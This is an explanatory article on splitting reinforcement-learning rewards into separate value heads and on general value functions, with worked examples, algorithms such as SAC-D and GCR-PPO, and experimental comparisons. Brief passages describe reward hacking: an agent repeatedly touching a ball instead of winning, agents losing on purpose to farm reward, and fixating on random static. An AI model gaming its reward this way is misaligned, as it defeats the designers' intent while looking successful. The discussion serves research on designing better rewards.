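# Decomposed rewards and general value functions in reinforcement learning agents

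## Rewards, value functions and the case for keeping rewards separate

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events, and in many practical tasks it is a sum of several numbers. One example is Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that researchers often use for testing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, lists the parts of the Lunar Lander reward: 100 for a safe landing, minus 100 for a crash, penalties for fuel burned by the main and side engines, and smaller terms for angle, speed, closeness to the pad and leg contact. A standard agent receives only the sum at each step and learns to predict a single total of future reward.

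A smaller family of agents receives each reward component (one of the several reward signals) separately. The agent's neural network has a value head for each component, an output that predicts the future total of that component alone. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, it needs a rule, called the aggregator, to combine these predictions. A more general design uses general value functions (GVFs), which are learned predictions of the future amount of any signal, not just reward. For example, a GVF could predict how often a robot's bumper will touch something if the robot keeps driving forward.

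### One agent in a corridor

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) works through an example small enough to follow by hand. An agent moves in a vertical corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The cell it occupies is its *state*, and in every state it has two *actions*, up and down. The episode ends when the agent leaves by either exit. The *reward* is 1 for leaving by the bottom exit and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The best policy here is to always go down.

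A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much more: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from the present step on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, going straight down gives a return of 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top. If γ were 1, moving up or down from the middle cell would be equally good, because the agent could still come back and reach the bottom exit later.

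The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and then following a given policy. An action's value therefore depends on the policy followed afterwards, which is called the prediction's *assumed policy*.

At the start the agent has no information about where the reward is. It begins with a table of zeros and corrects one entry after each move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

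Here s′ is the state the move leads to, and the learning rate η is the fraction of the correction to apply. The expression in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction from the new state, minus the old prediction. Suppose the agent has found the bottom exit once, so the entry for going down from the bottom cell is 1 and every other entry is still 0. It now steps from the middle cell to the bottom one. The reward is 0 and the best entry in the new cell is 1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for going down from the middle cell rises from 0 to 0.45. On the next pass the error is 0.45 and the entry rises to 0.675, and so on towards 0.9. The reward for this step is always 0, so the whole correction comes from the prediction for the bottom cell.

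The "max" in the formula makes this method *Q-learning*, which is *off-policy*, meaning it learns the values of the behaviour that looks best, whatever the agent does. The difference matters because a learning agent has to explore, so it sometimes takes a random action. Suppose the agent has just reached the bottom cell and its next action is a random step up, whose entry is still 0. Q-learning's target stays at 0.9, because the random step doesn't affect it. Sarsa, an *on-policy* method, uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one, so its target is 0. Sarsa therefore learns values for the agent's actual behaviour, including its random actions.

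A table is enough for three cells, but in larger worlds a neural network replaces it. Many modern designs also split the agent into an *actor*, which holds the policy and chooses actions, and a *critic*, which learns the values. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the critic's TD error is the feedback that improves the actor. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose it again.

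### What the sum leaves out

In another version of the corridor, the top exit gives 2 units of food and no damage, and the bottom exit gives 10 units of food and 8 of damage. Both exits are worth 2 in total and are two moves from the middle cell, so with γ = 0.9 both actions there have a Q-value of 1.8.

| Action from the middle cell | Food | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
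| Down | 9.0 | −7.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that has learned only the last column is indifferent between the safe small meal and the dangerous large one, and an engineer who reads its entire table cannot tell them apart. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every head has the same assumed policy, multiplying each component's Q-value by its weight and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value of the summed reward. But nobody can recover the components 9 and −7.2 from 1.8 alone.

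There is still a reasonable case for adding the rewards together, because an agent has to rank its actions and one number per action gives a ranking. The *reward hypothesis*, which Murphy quotes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, makes the stronger claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even someone who fully accepts the hypothesis may want to see the component rewards. The breakdown doesn't improve the choice of action if the weights are right and will stay right, but it is useful when a person has to understand the choice, later wants different weights, or got the reward wrong in the first place.

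### Three claims and an older motive

Those situations correspond to the three claims that separate values are easier to interpret, easier to edit and harder to exploit than one summed reward.

The most straightforward reason to keep rewards separate is interpretation. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. A single Q-value shows that the agent preferred swerving, but not whether it was steering towards the goal or away from an obstacle. Separate values for progress and crashes would show which. They also point to the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward added up more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths. The breakdown is only useful if each value is accurate for what the agent will go on to do, and in some designs it is not.

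The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed keeping rewards separate so that an agent's priorities can be edited after training. Suppose the owner of the corridor agent decides that damage should count double. With separate heads, the owner can calculate that the new totals are 1.8 for up and 9 − 14.4 = −5.4 for down. The agent with one summed value must learn again, because it has no separate values to recalculate from. More generally, MacGlashan and colleagues point out that changing the component weights doesn't change what any head has to predict, so a designer can evaluate the current policy under any weights.

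The restriction to the current policy matters, however, because the figure of −5.4 assumes that the agent, once in the bottom cell, continues through the exit as it would have under the old weights. Under the new weights it would do better to turn round and climb back, which makes stepping down worth about 1.46. Here the agent should go up in either case, but in a bigger world the outdated value could change which action it chooses.

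The claim about exploitation concerns *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its measured reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. In an example from Murphy, an agent that earns a small reward for each contact with the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match.

The argument for separate rewards is that a large enough gain in one component of a sum can offset any loss in the others, while an aggregator with access to the components can reject such a trade-off. For example, a rule that bars any action with a damage value below −5 makes the corridor agent go up, an action that only ties for best under the plain sum. This benefit depends on the rule. If the aggregator is itself a weighted sum, and the heads are accurate and share an assumed policy, actions are ranked as they would be with one summed reward, and the same exploits remain. The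 only advantage then is that a person looking at the heads might notice something odd. Separation also doesn't fix a badly chosen component, such as the reward for touching the ball.

Most researchers first split rewards into parts to speed up learning, as Juozapaitis and colleagues note, rather than for any of the reasons above. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows where the speed can come from. In one of its tasks, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid has to eat five fruits, which lie in five of ten possible places. The value of a move depends on the agent's position and on which places still hold fruit, which gives over 60,000 combinations. A head responsible for a single place needs only the agent's position and whether that one fruit is still there. The divided agent clearly outperformed an undivided one with the same network.

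The saving depends on leaving the other nine places out of each head's assumed policy, and van Seijen and colleagues accept that the resulting behaviour is generally not optimal. Russell and Zimdars had earlier pointed to a similar saving in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, since a subagent with its own reward can sometimes work with far fewer states and actions.

The engineering motive persists in robotics, where *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives the limits of a single value function as a reason for splitting it. However, splitting does not always speed up learning. More heads mean more things to predict, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that a straightforward split did significantly worse than the undivided algorithm until they altered the training. Faster learning is also weak evidence for the other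 claims, because an agent can collect fruit quickly with heads whose predictions don't match its own behaviour, and those heads would mislead anyone who tried to read or edit them.

### The same question in brains

Neuroscientists have a version of this dispute, over whether the brain uses one teaching signal or several. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many midbrain dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as a TD error would. They fire more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected one fails to arrive, and no differently when a reward is fully predicted. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that the classical model built on this finding has a single value function, which suggests one teaching signal broadcast across the brain. The rival view has several signals, each with its own target. In fruit flies, different dopamine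 neurons serve different compartments of the learning centre, and *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* draws a parallel with mammals, whose dopamine neurons often differ according to the region they project to. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that teaches without carrying value. Several groups now propose parallel value functions, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. But differences among dopamine neurons do not prove that the brain keeps separate rewards. *Correctness is its own reward* lists several theories of these differences, including one that ties them to different parts of a single reward's distribution and another that ties them to different portions of the cortex's representation of the situation. These possibilities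 are hard to separate in an animal, but in software a researcher can build one agent with a single error signal and another with several, then compare them on the same task.

### Similar names, different ideas

An *ensemble* also has several value outputs, but they all estimate the same thing. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, trains two networks to predict the same Q-value and uses the lower estimate, because learned values tend to be too high. If the two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, whereas a food head and a damage head can differ by any amount and both be right. The adapted agent has two networks, each with a head for every reward component.

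Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the distribution of the return as well as its average. An action that always returns 5 and an action that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability have the same Q-value but different distributions. Neither distribution shows how much of the return comes from food and how much from damage. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) combines distributional learning with separate rewards.

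The term *value decomposition* has two meanings. MacGlashan and colleagues use it for splitting one agent's value by reward component. In multi-agent research, it usually means dividing the value of a team's shared reward among the members so that each can choose its own action, as in VDN and QMIX, which Murphy's survey covers. The mathematics is close enough that Juozapaitis and colleagues reused a learning rule meant for several agents in a single agent, replacing each agent with a reward type.

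## One value head for each reward component

Splitting one agent's value by reward component rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose the reward at every step is a weighted sum of m components:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the component weight. Substituting the weighted sum into the Q-value for a policy π puts a sum over components inside a sum over time. The two sums can change places, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the weights move outside:

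$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{i}w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{i}w_iQ_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The components don't have to be independent. The equation still holds if, for example, a robot collides mostly when it is hurrying. Each component can also be a complicated function of the state and action, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, because only the way the components are combined has to be linear.

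For example, a delivery robot might have three reward components, each with a weight of 1. One rewards deliveries, one penalises collisions, and one is positive when the battery charges and negative when it drains. The robot can drive fast, drive slowly, or charge first.

| Action | Delivery | Collision | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −6 | −1 | 3 |
| Slow | 7 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
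| Charge | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The robot picks Slow. Driving fast would earn more from deliveries, but the expected collisions reduce its total value by 6. Charging still has a delivery value of 2, because the robot can deliver something afterwards.

The identity fails if the reward is not a sum. Suppose the robot earns 1 only when a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged, and that each of these happens half the time. Two separate heads would predict 0.5 and 0.5 whether the two always happen together, which makes the expected reward 0.5, or never do, which makes it 0. No formula can therefore recover the expected reward from those two predictions alone. It also depends on how the components vary together, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* captures by learning the joint distribution of the component returns. A simpler fix is to make "on time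 and undamaged" a component of its own.

The heads' predictions also don't generally add up to the value of the summed reward if their discount factors differ. Suppose a delivery worth 1 and a collision worth −1 both come ten steps from now. They cancel in the summed reward, so a single critic predicts 0 whatever its discount. A delivery head with a discount of 0.9 predicts 0.349 and a collision head with a discount of 0.99 predicts −0.904, which add up to about −0.56. That total is a usable score, and some agents need one like it, but it isn't the value of the summed reward. The heads must also evaluate the same policy. If the delivery head evaluated reckless driving and the collision head evaluated careful driving, their total would mix returns from two policies and wouldn't describe a robot following either one.

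### Adding heads to an actor-critic

MacGlashan and colleagues turn the identity into a recipe for modifying an existing actor-critic algorithm:

1. Give the Q-network one output per reward component instead of a single output.
2. Update each output by the algorithm's usual rule, with that component's reward in place of the summed reward.
3. Multiply the outputs by the component weights and add them, then improve the policy on this total as before.

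Suppose the robot drives slowly for one step and receives rewards of 0, 0 and −0.2, and the heads predict values of 7.5, −1 and −1 for the next state. With γ = 0.9, the three targets are 6.75, −0.9 and −1.1, which add up to 4.75. An ordinary critic would get the same target from the summed reward of −0.2 and a total prediction of 5.5. In principle, the actor therefore learns from the same total as before, although errors in the separate predictions can make that total less accurate.

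SAC-D is the result of applying this recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are, so that the agent doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. The bonus is part of the total that the actor maximises, so MacGlashan and colleagues treat it as one more reward component with its own head. For m ordinary components, the targets form a vector of m + 1 numbers:

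$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a';\bar\theta_j),\qquad r_{m+1}=-\gamma\,\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')$$

Here a′ is an action sampled from the current policy in the next state, α sets the size of the entropy bonus, and $\bar\theta_j$ is a slowly updated copy of one of SAC's two Q-networks. Every head uses the same a′, which gives them all the same assumed policy. (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign in front of the logarithm, but its statement of ordinary SAC includes it. Anyone copying the algorithm should put it back, since without it the agent would earn a bonus for being predictable.)

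The choice of j matters. SAC guards against overestimates by using the lower of its two networks' predictions, and applying this rule literally would mean taking the minimum separately for each head. Suppose one network predicts (8, −2, −1) for driving slowly and the other predicts (6, −0.5, −1), with totals of 5 and 4.5. The head-by-head minimum is (6, −2, −1), which totals 3, well below either network's total. Since each target feeds into later ones, this downward bias can build up. The overestimates arise because the policy is trained to maximize the total, so the correction should apply to the total. SAC-D therefore uses all the predictions of the network with the lower total, here the second.

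The other change is in the layers that the heads share. Each head has its own prediction error, and training adjusts the shared parameters to reduce all of these errors. A *gradient conflict* occurs when a step that reduces one head's error increases another's. For example, suppose the delivery error falls fastest when two shared parameters move in the direction (1, 1), and the collision error when they move in the direction (−3, 1). Training on both moves the parameters along the average, (−1, 1). To a first approximation, each head's improvement is the dot product of this step with the direction that reduces its error fastest. This is 4 for collisions and 0 for deliveries, because the collision error has the larger gradient.

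MacGlashan and colleagues handle this with Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. It searches near the average step for the step that most helps whichever head gains least. They set the search radius to half the length of the average step. In this example the best step is (−0.5, 1.5), which improves deliveries by 1 and collisions by 3. In their experiments, the heads with the largest errors tended to get the smallest weights in the update. These gradient weights affect only how the critic learns and are separate from the component weights, which express what the designer wants.

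### How SAC-D compares with ordinary SAC

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the algorithms on eight simulated control tasks: Lunar Lander, a two-legged walker on easy and on hard ground, and five other bodies that must learn to move forward. The reward in all eight was already a sum, so they only had to expose its parts. They trained each version ten times per task with settings previously published for SAC, and did not tune the new versions separately.

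| Version | Minimum over the two networks | CAGrad | Result against SAC | Training steps per second, hard walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | on its single value | no | baseline | 174 |
| Naive SAC-D | head by head | no | significantly worse overall | not given |
| SAC-D | on the total | no | similar or slightly worse on most tasks, much worse on Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | on the total | yes | slightly better overall, with more spread | 26 |

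Separate heads can be harder to train than a single critic that predicts their sum, as happened with Ant, a simulated four-legged body. Episodes in Ant rarely end in failure, even with an untrained policy, so the agent has few early endings to learn from. When one occurs, every head's future total suddenly drops to zero. Suppose the progress head was predicting 50 and the control-cost head −40. A single critic would have predicted 10, for a squared error of 100, while the two heads' squared errors add up to 4,100. MacGlashan and colleagues found very large critic errors of this kind, and suggest that the partial cancellation of positive and negative values in the sum may have protected ordinary SAC. When they trained on a version of Ant that never ends early, the errors shrank and the gap between SAC and SAC-D mostly closed. CAGrad also fixed the problem, by reducing the weight of the outsized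 gradients.

On the hard walker, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC. The training program collected data and updated the network in parallel, so the slower algorithm might have seen a different mix of data. The researchers reran the comparison with the two processes synchronized, and SAC-D with CAGrad was still ahead after a million updates. They make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

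So separate heads need not lower final performance, at least on these eight tasks, but the best-performing version trains at about a seventh of SAC's speed. MacGlashan and colleagues intended the heads for diagnosis, which includes measuring how much each reward component influences the agent's choices. They also used the heads to phase in one penalty during training.

### A separate head for curiosity

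Some agents have two value heads because their two rewards are added up over different time spans. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and an agent that acts at random often finds none. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) adds an *intrinsic* reward for reaching unfamiliar situations to the game's own *extrinsic* reward.

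The novelty measure uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on whatever the agent sees. The intrinsic reward is the second network's prediction error, which is large in a new room and small after many visits. Predicting a fixed network avoids a known problem with using the error in predicting the next image as the reward. With that reward, an agent could keep collecting reward by watching a television that shows random static.

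The extrinsic return should stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose, and repeat this forever. The intrinsic return should continue into the next game, where the agent can still find new rooms. If it stopped at game over, the agent would undervalue a risky jump towards a hidden room. A single value head cannot treat the two returns differently, so Burda and colleagues train one head for each and add them, $V=V_E+V_I$. Each head can also have its own discount factor. The linear identity fails harmlessly here, because the sum is exactly the mixed objective the designers chose.

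They then tested whether the second head helps by itself. To their surprise, a single head did slightly better than two when both returns stopped at game over and had the same discount factor of 0.99. When the intrinsic return continued past game over, the agent found more rooms, though its average score hardly changed. In a further test, raising the extrinsic discount factor improved performance, while raising the intrinsic one hurt exploration. The benefit therefore came from treating the two rewards differently, which separate heads made possible. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

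The heads don't need different discounts, however. One agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) has a second Q-value head for the same kind of intrinsic reward, and both heads use a discount of 0.997. The paper warns against comparing this agent directly with its single-head agents, because learning the extra prediction may improve the shared layers regardless of the intrinsic reward's effect.

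### Where the components come from

A designer has usually written the reward components already. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-legged robot on six components: completing a stride, moving forward, motor effort, the height of the pelvis, its tilt, and a penalty of 50 for falling. Each component had its own value head, and all the heads evaluated the same policy. Because the components have names, an engineer who sees a bad value under "motor effort" has some idea where to look.

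Rewards can also be split for a purely mathematical reason. A logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so an agent that stores its values on a logarithmic scale cannot handle penalties directly. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a solution with two reward channels, one for gains and one for the size of losses, with weights of +1 and −1. Both channels stay positive, and the agent then subtracts the loss value from the gain value. This split puts every kind of penalty in the same channel, so it gives little information about why an action is bad.

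Sometimes the agent receives only the total reward and has to learn the components. Any total can be split in infinitely many ways, most of them useless. For example, two components could each get half the reward, or one could get all of it and the other none. The learning method therefore needs a criterion for choosing a split, beyond requiring that the components add up to the total.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for components that an agent can pursue one at a time. Let $U_i^{\pi_j}$ be the future total of component i that an agent collects while pursuing only component j. Their method looks for the split with the highest score on

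$$J=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s)-\sum_{i\neq j}U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\Big]$$

The first sum is large when every component is worth pursuing, and the second is small when pursuing one component yields little reward from the others. On a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, the method with two components divided the corners into two halves of the grid, and with four it gave each corner its own component. But some runs collapsed early in training, in one case with all four corners in a single component. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving extra weight to whichever component was closest to becoming empty. The method also has to run every policy from the same starting state, so researchers must be able to reset the environment at will, which is easy in a game but usually impossible with a physical robot.

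On three Atari games, the learned components mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. This division reflects real structure in the game, but "reward obtained in the lower left" explains little of what the agent does.

*RD2*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues, uses a different criterion that needs no resets. Each component should depend on as little of the state as possible, but also on something the others don't. In their test world, an agent gets 2 for finding treasure and −2 for running into a monster, and the learning method receives only the sum. A sum of 0 can mean that nothing happened or that both happened at once. The trained network predicted 0.11 for treasure and −0.15 for the monster when nothing happened, and 1.92 and −1.84 when both happened. It can learn to separate the rewards because the agent often meets one without the other, and a component that depends only on the positions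 of the agent and the treasure cannot account for the monster.

The separation was less clean in Atari games. In one example from Gopher, where catching a gopher earned 0.8, the component that had specialised in gophers predicted 0.61 and the component for filling holes predicted 0.21, so about a quarter of the reward was on the wrong head. Lin and colleagues still report much faster learning than with Rainbow, a strong single-reward agent, once the components had become reliable. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method that also beat Rainbow on the games tested, with two or three learned components. These results support using learned components to speed up training. They are weaker support for interpretation or editing, because learned components are unlabelled and someone has to work out what each one stands for before they can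 sensibly change its weight.

### Robots with several critics

Separate values have become common in robotics, mostly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In PPO the critic predicts the value of the current state, not of each action. The actor learns from the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Using several heads or several critics gives an advantage for each reward component or group of components.

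Such a critic is less informative than the delivery robot's table because it could not compare Fast with Slow. It would give only one delivery value and one collision value for the robot's current situation. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, noting that the critic's predictions are less closely linked to the agent's decisions when the policy learns from observed returns.

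Robotics researchers split the critic mainly to make training easier. *GUIDE* (2026), on legged navigation, and *PUMA* (2026), on four-legged parkour, use separate critics for frequent small rewards and rare large ones to estimate each kind better. *APEX* (2025) uses one critic for imitating an expert's style and another for the task, partly to make the result less sensitive to the reward weights. In *SkillX* (2026), on humanoid soccer, the heads correspond to skills rather than reward components. A command selects or blends the heads, so they don't add up to one total as the delivery robot's heads do.

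Combining the advantages can change the objective. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) normalises the advantages for locomotion, manipulation and foot contact separately before adding them. If the usual normalisation divides each by its own spread, small, steady advantages are scaled up relative to large, variable ones. The effective weights of the components then change during training without anyone choosing the new values. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing all the advantages by one common number, which preserves their relative sizes.

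Munn and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how much the heads contribute. In their method, GCR-PPO, every reward component has a value head and produces its own gradient for the actor, whereas SAC-D applies CAGrad to the critic. The designer marks some components as tasks, such as running forward, and others as regularisers, such as saving energy. When a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task's, the algorithm removes the conflicting part from the regulariser's gradient. In the earlier example, if the task's gradient is (1, 1) and the regulariser's is (−3, 1), the regulariser's becomes (−2, 2), which no longer works against the task. The algorithm treats conflicts between two tasks, or between two regularisers, symmetrically.

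The experiments compared this method with ordinary PPO on 13 standard simulated robot tasks and two purpose-built tasks with extra objectives. Each percentage is the difference between the method's score and PPO's, divided by the average of the two.

| Version | 13 standard tasks | Two custom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads only | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Heads and conflict removal, no priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% |
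| Heads, conflict removal and priorities (GCR-PPO) | +4.6% | +41.2% |

Separate value heads alone made little difference on the standard tasks and hurt performance on the custom ones. The large gain required the rule about which rewards take precedence, and most of it came from one task, a running humanoid, which improved by 79.7%, compared with 2.6% for throwing. On the standard tasks, GCR-PPO beat PPO on 10 of 13 tasks and helped most where gradients conflicted most. In the slowest case, training took 54% longer.

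Other comparisons are also mixed. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* reports that an earlier multi-head version of PPO, based on Huang and colleagues' method, beat ordinary PPO on four of six tasks and did worse on the other two, clearly so on Ant. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and reach for targets, once with a single critic and once with separate critics for the legs and the arm. The robot trained with separate critics reached its targets 3.5 times faster when standing. But the test held the fingers open, and the single-critic robot had spent most of its training controlling its own fingers. When it could control them again, the gap fell to 1.3 times. The two runs also differed in their training schedules, reward weights and update rules, and Yardımcı draws no causal conclusion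 from them. Yardımcı does cite earlier studies with direct comparisons. In one, replacing three critics with one made a humanoid's hand less accurate.

### Language models and image generators

Language-model training usually uses one value head or none. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in PPO-style training from human feedback, the head often predicts the expected reward including penalties, such as the one for drifting too far from a reference model, so a single number combines quality and drift. Other popular methods, such as GRPO and RLOO, have no learned critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes how they sample several responses to the same prompt and use the rewards to judge each one.

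Image generation offers a closer parallel to the robot examples. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares a critic with a small head for each of three rewards to one with a single shared head. The separate heads gave better results on all three rewards, possibly because rewards on different scales interfere less when each has its own output.

A training method can also keep rewards separate without predicting them. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) uses one reward for describing an image adequately and another for answering correctly. It compares responses on each reward separately, then weights the two training signals, so it does not mix credit for a good description with credit for a right answer. But the trained model has no value heads, so nobody can read the expected value of either reward from it or change its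 behaviour by reweighting the two rewards.

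## General value functions: predictions of many signals at once

General value functions learn by the same TD update as the value heads described so far, with some other signal, such as a motor's current, in place of the reward. In the format that Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, gave them, each has four parts, and a designer can choose each part freely:

- the *cumulant* c, which is the signal to add up
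- the assumed policy π
- the *continuation function* γ, which gives the share of the future that still counts after each step
- the *terminal value* z, a final amount that enters the total when the counting stops

The total and its expected value are then

$$G_t=c_t+(1-\gamma_{t+1})\,z_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+1}\,G_{t+1},\qquad q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,]$$

Here $c_t$ is the signal from the current step, while $\gamma_{t+1}$ and $z_{t+1}$ depend on the next state. Sutton and colleagues interpret the continuation γ as the probability that the count continues after each step. When the count stops, z is added to it, but the robot carries on. An ordinary Q-value is the special case in which the cumulant is the reward, the continuation is a constant discount factor and the terminal value is 0.

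### From a question to a prediction

A general value function can express the question "How much current will the motor draw over the next two seconds if I keep turning?" The cumulant is the current reading, the assumed policy is to turn at every step, and the terminal value is 0. If the robot acts every 0.1 seconds, two seconds is 20 steps. A constant continuation γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ should be 0.95.

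Suppose the motor draws 4 amps for the first five steps and 1 amp after that. The exact two-second total is 4 × 5 + 15 = 35, or 3.5 amp-seconds once each step counts as a tenth of a second. The GVF's value is

$$4\,(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^4)+(0.95^5+0.95^6+\cdots)\approx 33.6$$

or about 3.4 amp-seconds. The two differ because the GVF's window has soft edges. It gives less weight to current late in the two seconds and some weight to current after them. For an exact window, the continuation would have to be 1 until the two seconds were up and then 0, and the robot would need a timer among its inputs.

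Other questions need different choices:

| Question | Cumulant | Assumed policy | Continuation | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until I reach an obstacle if I drive forward? | 1 per step | always forward | 1, then 0 when the front sensor passes a threshold | 0 |
| How many more moves will this game last? | 1 per move | current policy | 1, then 0 when the game ends | 0 |
| If I follow this wall to its end, how bright will it be there? | 0 | follow the wall | 1, then 0 where the wall ends | light reading |
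| Will I bump into a wall? | 1 for a blocked move | current policy | 1, then 0 after a blocked move | 0 |

The last question requires a continuation that depends on the whole transition, because a blocked move leaves the agent in the same state. White introduced this extension in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and showed that details of the continuation can change what an agent learns to do. In one example, a simulated taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off, with an extra penalty for turning. With a continuation of 0 at the pickup, the taxi arrived facing the wrong way for the rest of the trip and scored −8. With 0.1, some of the later penalty counted, and it scored −7.7. White also tried attaching the 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, instead of to a transition. That taxi kept returning to the pickup point and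 never delivered the passenger, because each return cut off all future penalties.

One GVF can also be defined in terms of another. Sutton and colleagues suggest defining "near an obstacle" as the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random driving. A second GVF can use that prediction as its terminal value to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle if it follows a wall to its end.

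### Many learners, one stream of experience

Horde is an architecture for learning many GVFs in parallel. At each step it converts the sensor readings into a list of features φ, which all the learners share. Each learner, which Sutton and colleagues call a "demon", has its own weights θ, and its prediction is the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi$. All the learners learn from the same sequence of actions and readings.

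The robot can do only one thing at a time, but its predictions may be about a thousand different policies. To learn about turning on-policy, the robot would have to keep turning until the count stopped. Off-policy learning can use a single turning step taken during other behaviour. It weights each step by the *importance ratio* ρ, the probability of the action under the assumed policy divided by its probability under the robot's actual behaviour. If the robot turns one time in five and the assumed policy always turns, each turning step has a weight of 5 and every other step has a weight of 0.

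Ordinary TD learning can diverge under this weighting. In a standard textbook example, state A leads to state B, every cumulant is 0, and the only feature is 1 in A and 2 in B. The predictions are θ for A and 2θ for B, and the correct θ is 0. Suppose θ starts at 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The TD error in A is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so θ rises to 1.08, and it keeps rising on every later visit to A. An on-policy learner would continue from B, receive a cumulant of 0, and lower θ again. If the robot's actions in B never match the assumed policy, that correction has a weight of 0 and θ grows without limit.

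The cause is that raising θ to match the target also raises the target. *Gradient temporal-difference* methods take this into account. They learn a second set of weights h, which predicts the TD error δ from the features, and use it to correct the first. In the simplest version, with φ′ for the next state's features and β for a second learning rate, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\rho\,\big[\delta\phi-\gamma(\phi^\top h)\,\phi'\big],\qquad h\leftarrow h+\beta\,\big[\rho\delta-\phi^\top h\big]\,\phi$$

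In the example, ρ is 1 and h approaches 0.8. The first bracket is then 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = −0.64, so θ falls from 1 to 0.936 and keeps falling towards 0.

These updates require little computation. The work per learner grows in proportion to the number of features, but if every feature is either 0 or 1, it depends mostly on how many are 1. In one of the robot studies below, 2,160 learners each used 457 active features, so computing all the predictions took about a million additions per step. An exact least-squares solution would need memory proportional to the square of the number of features.

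### Predictions on a physical robot

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. One learner predicted how many time steps would pass before the robot reached a wall. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and its prediction adapted each time the researchers moved the robot, first from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor.

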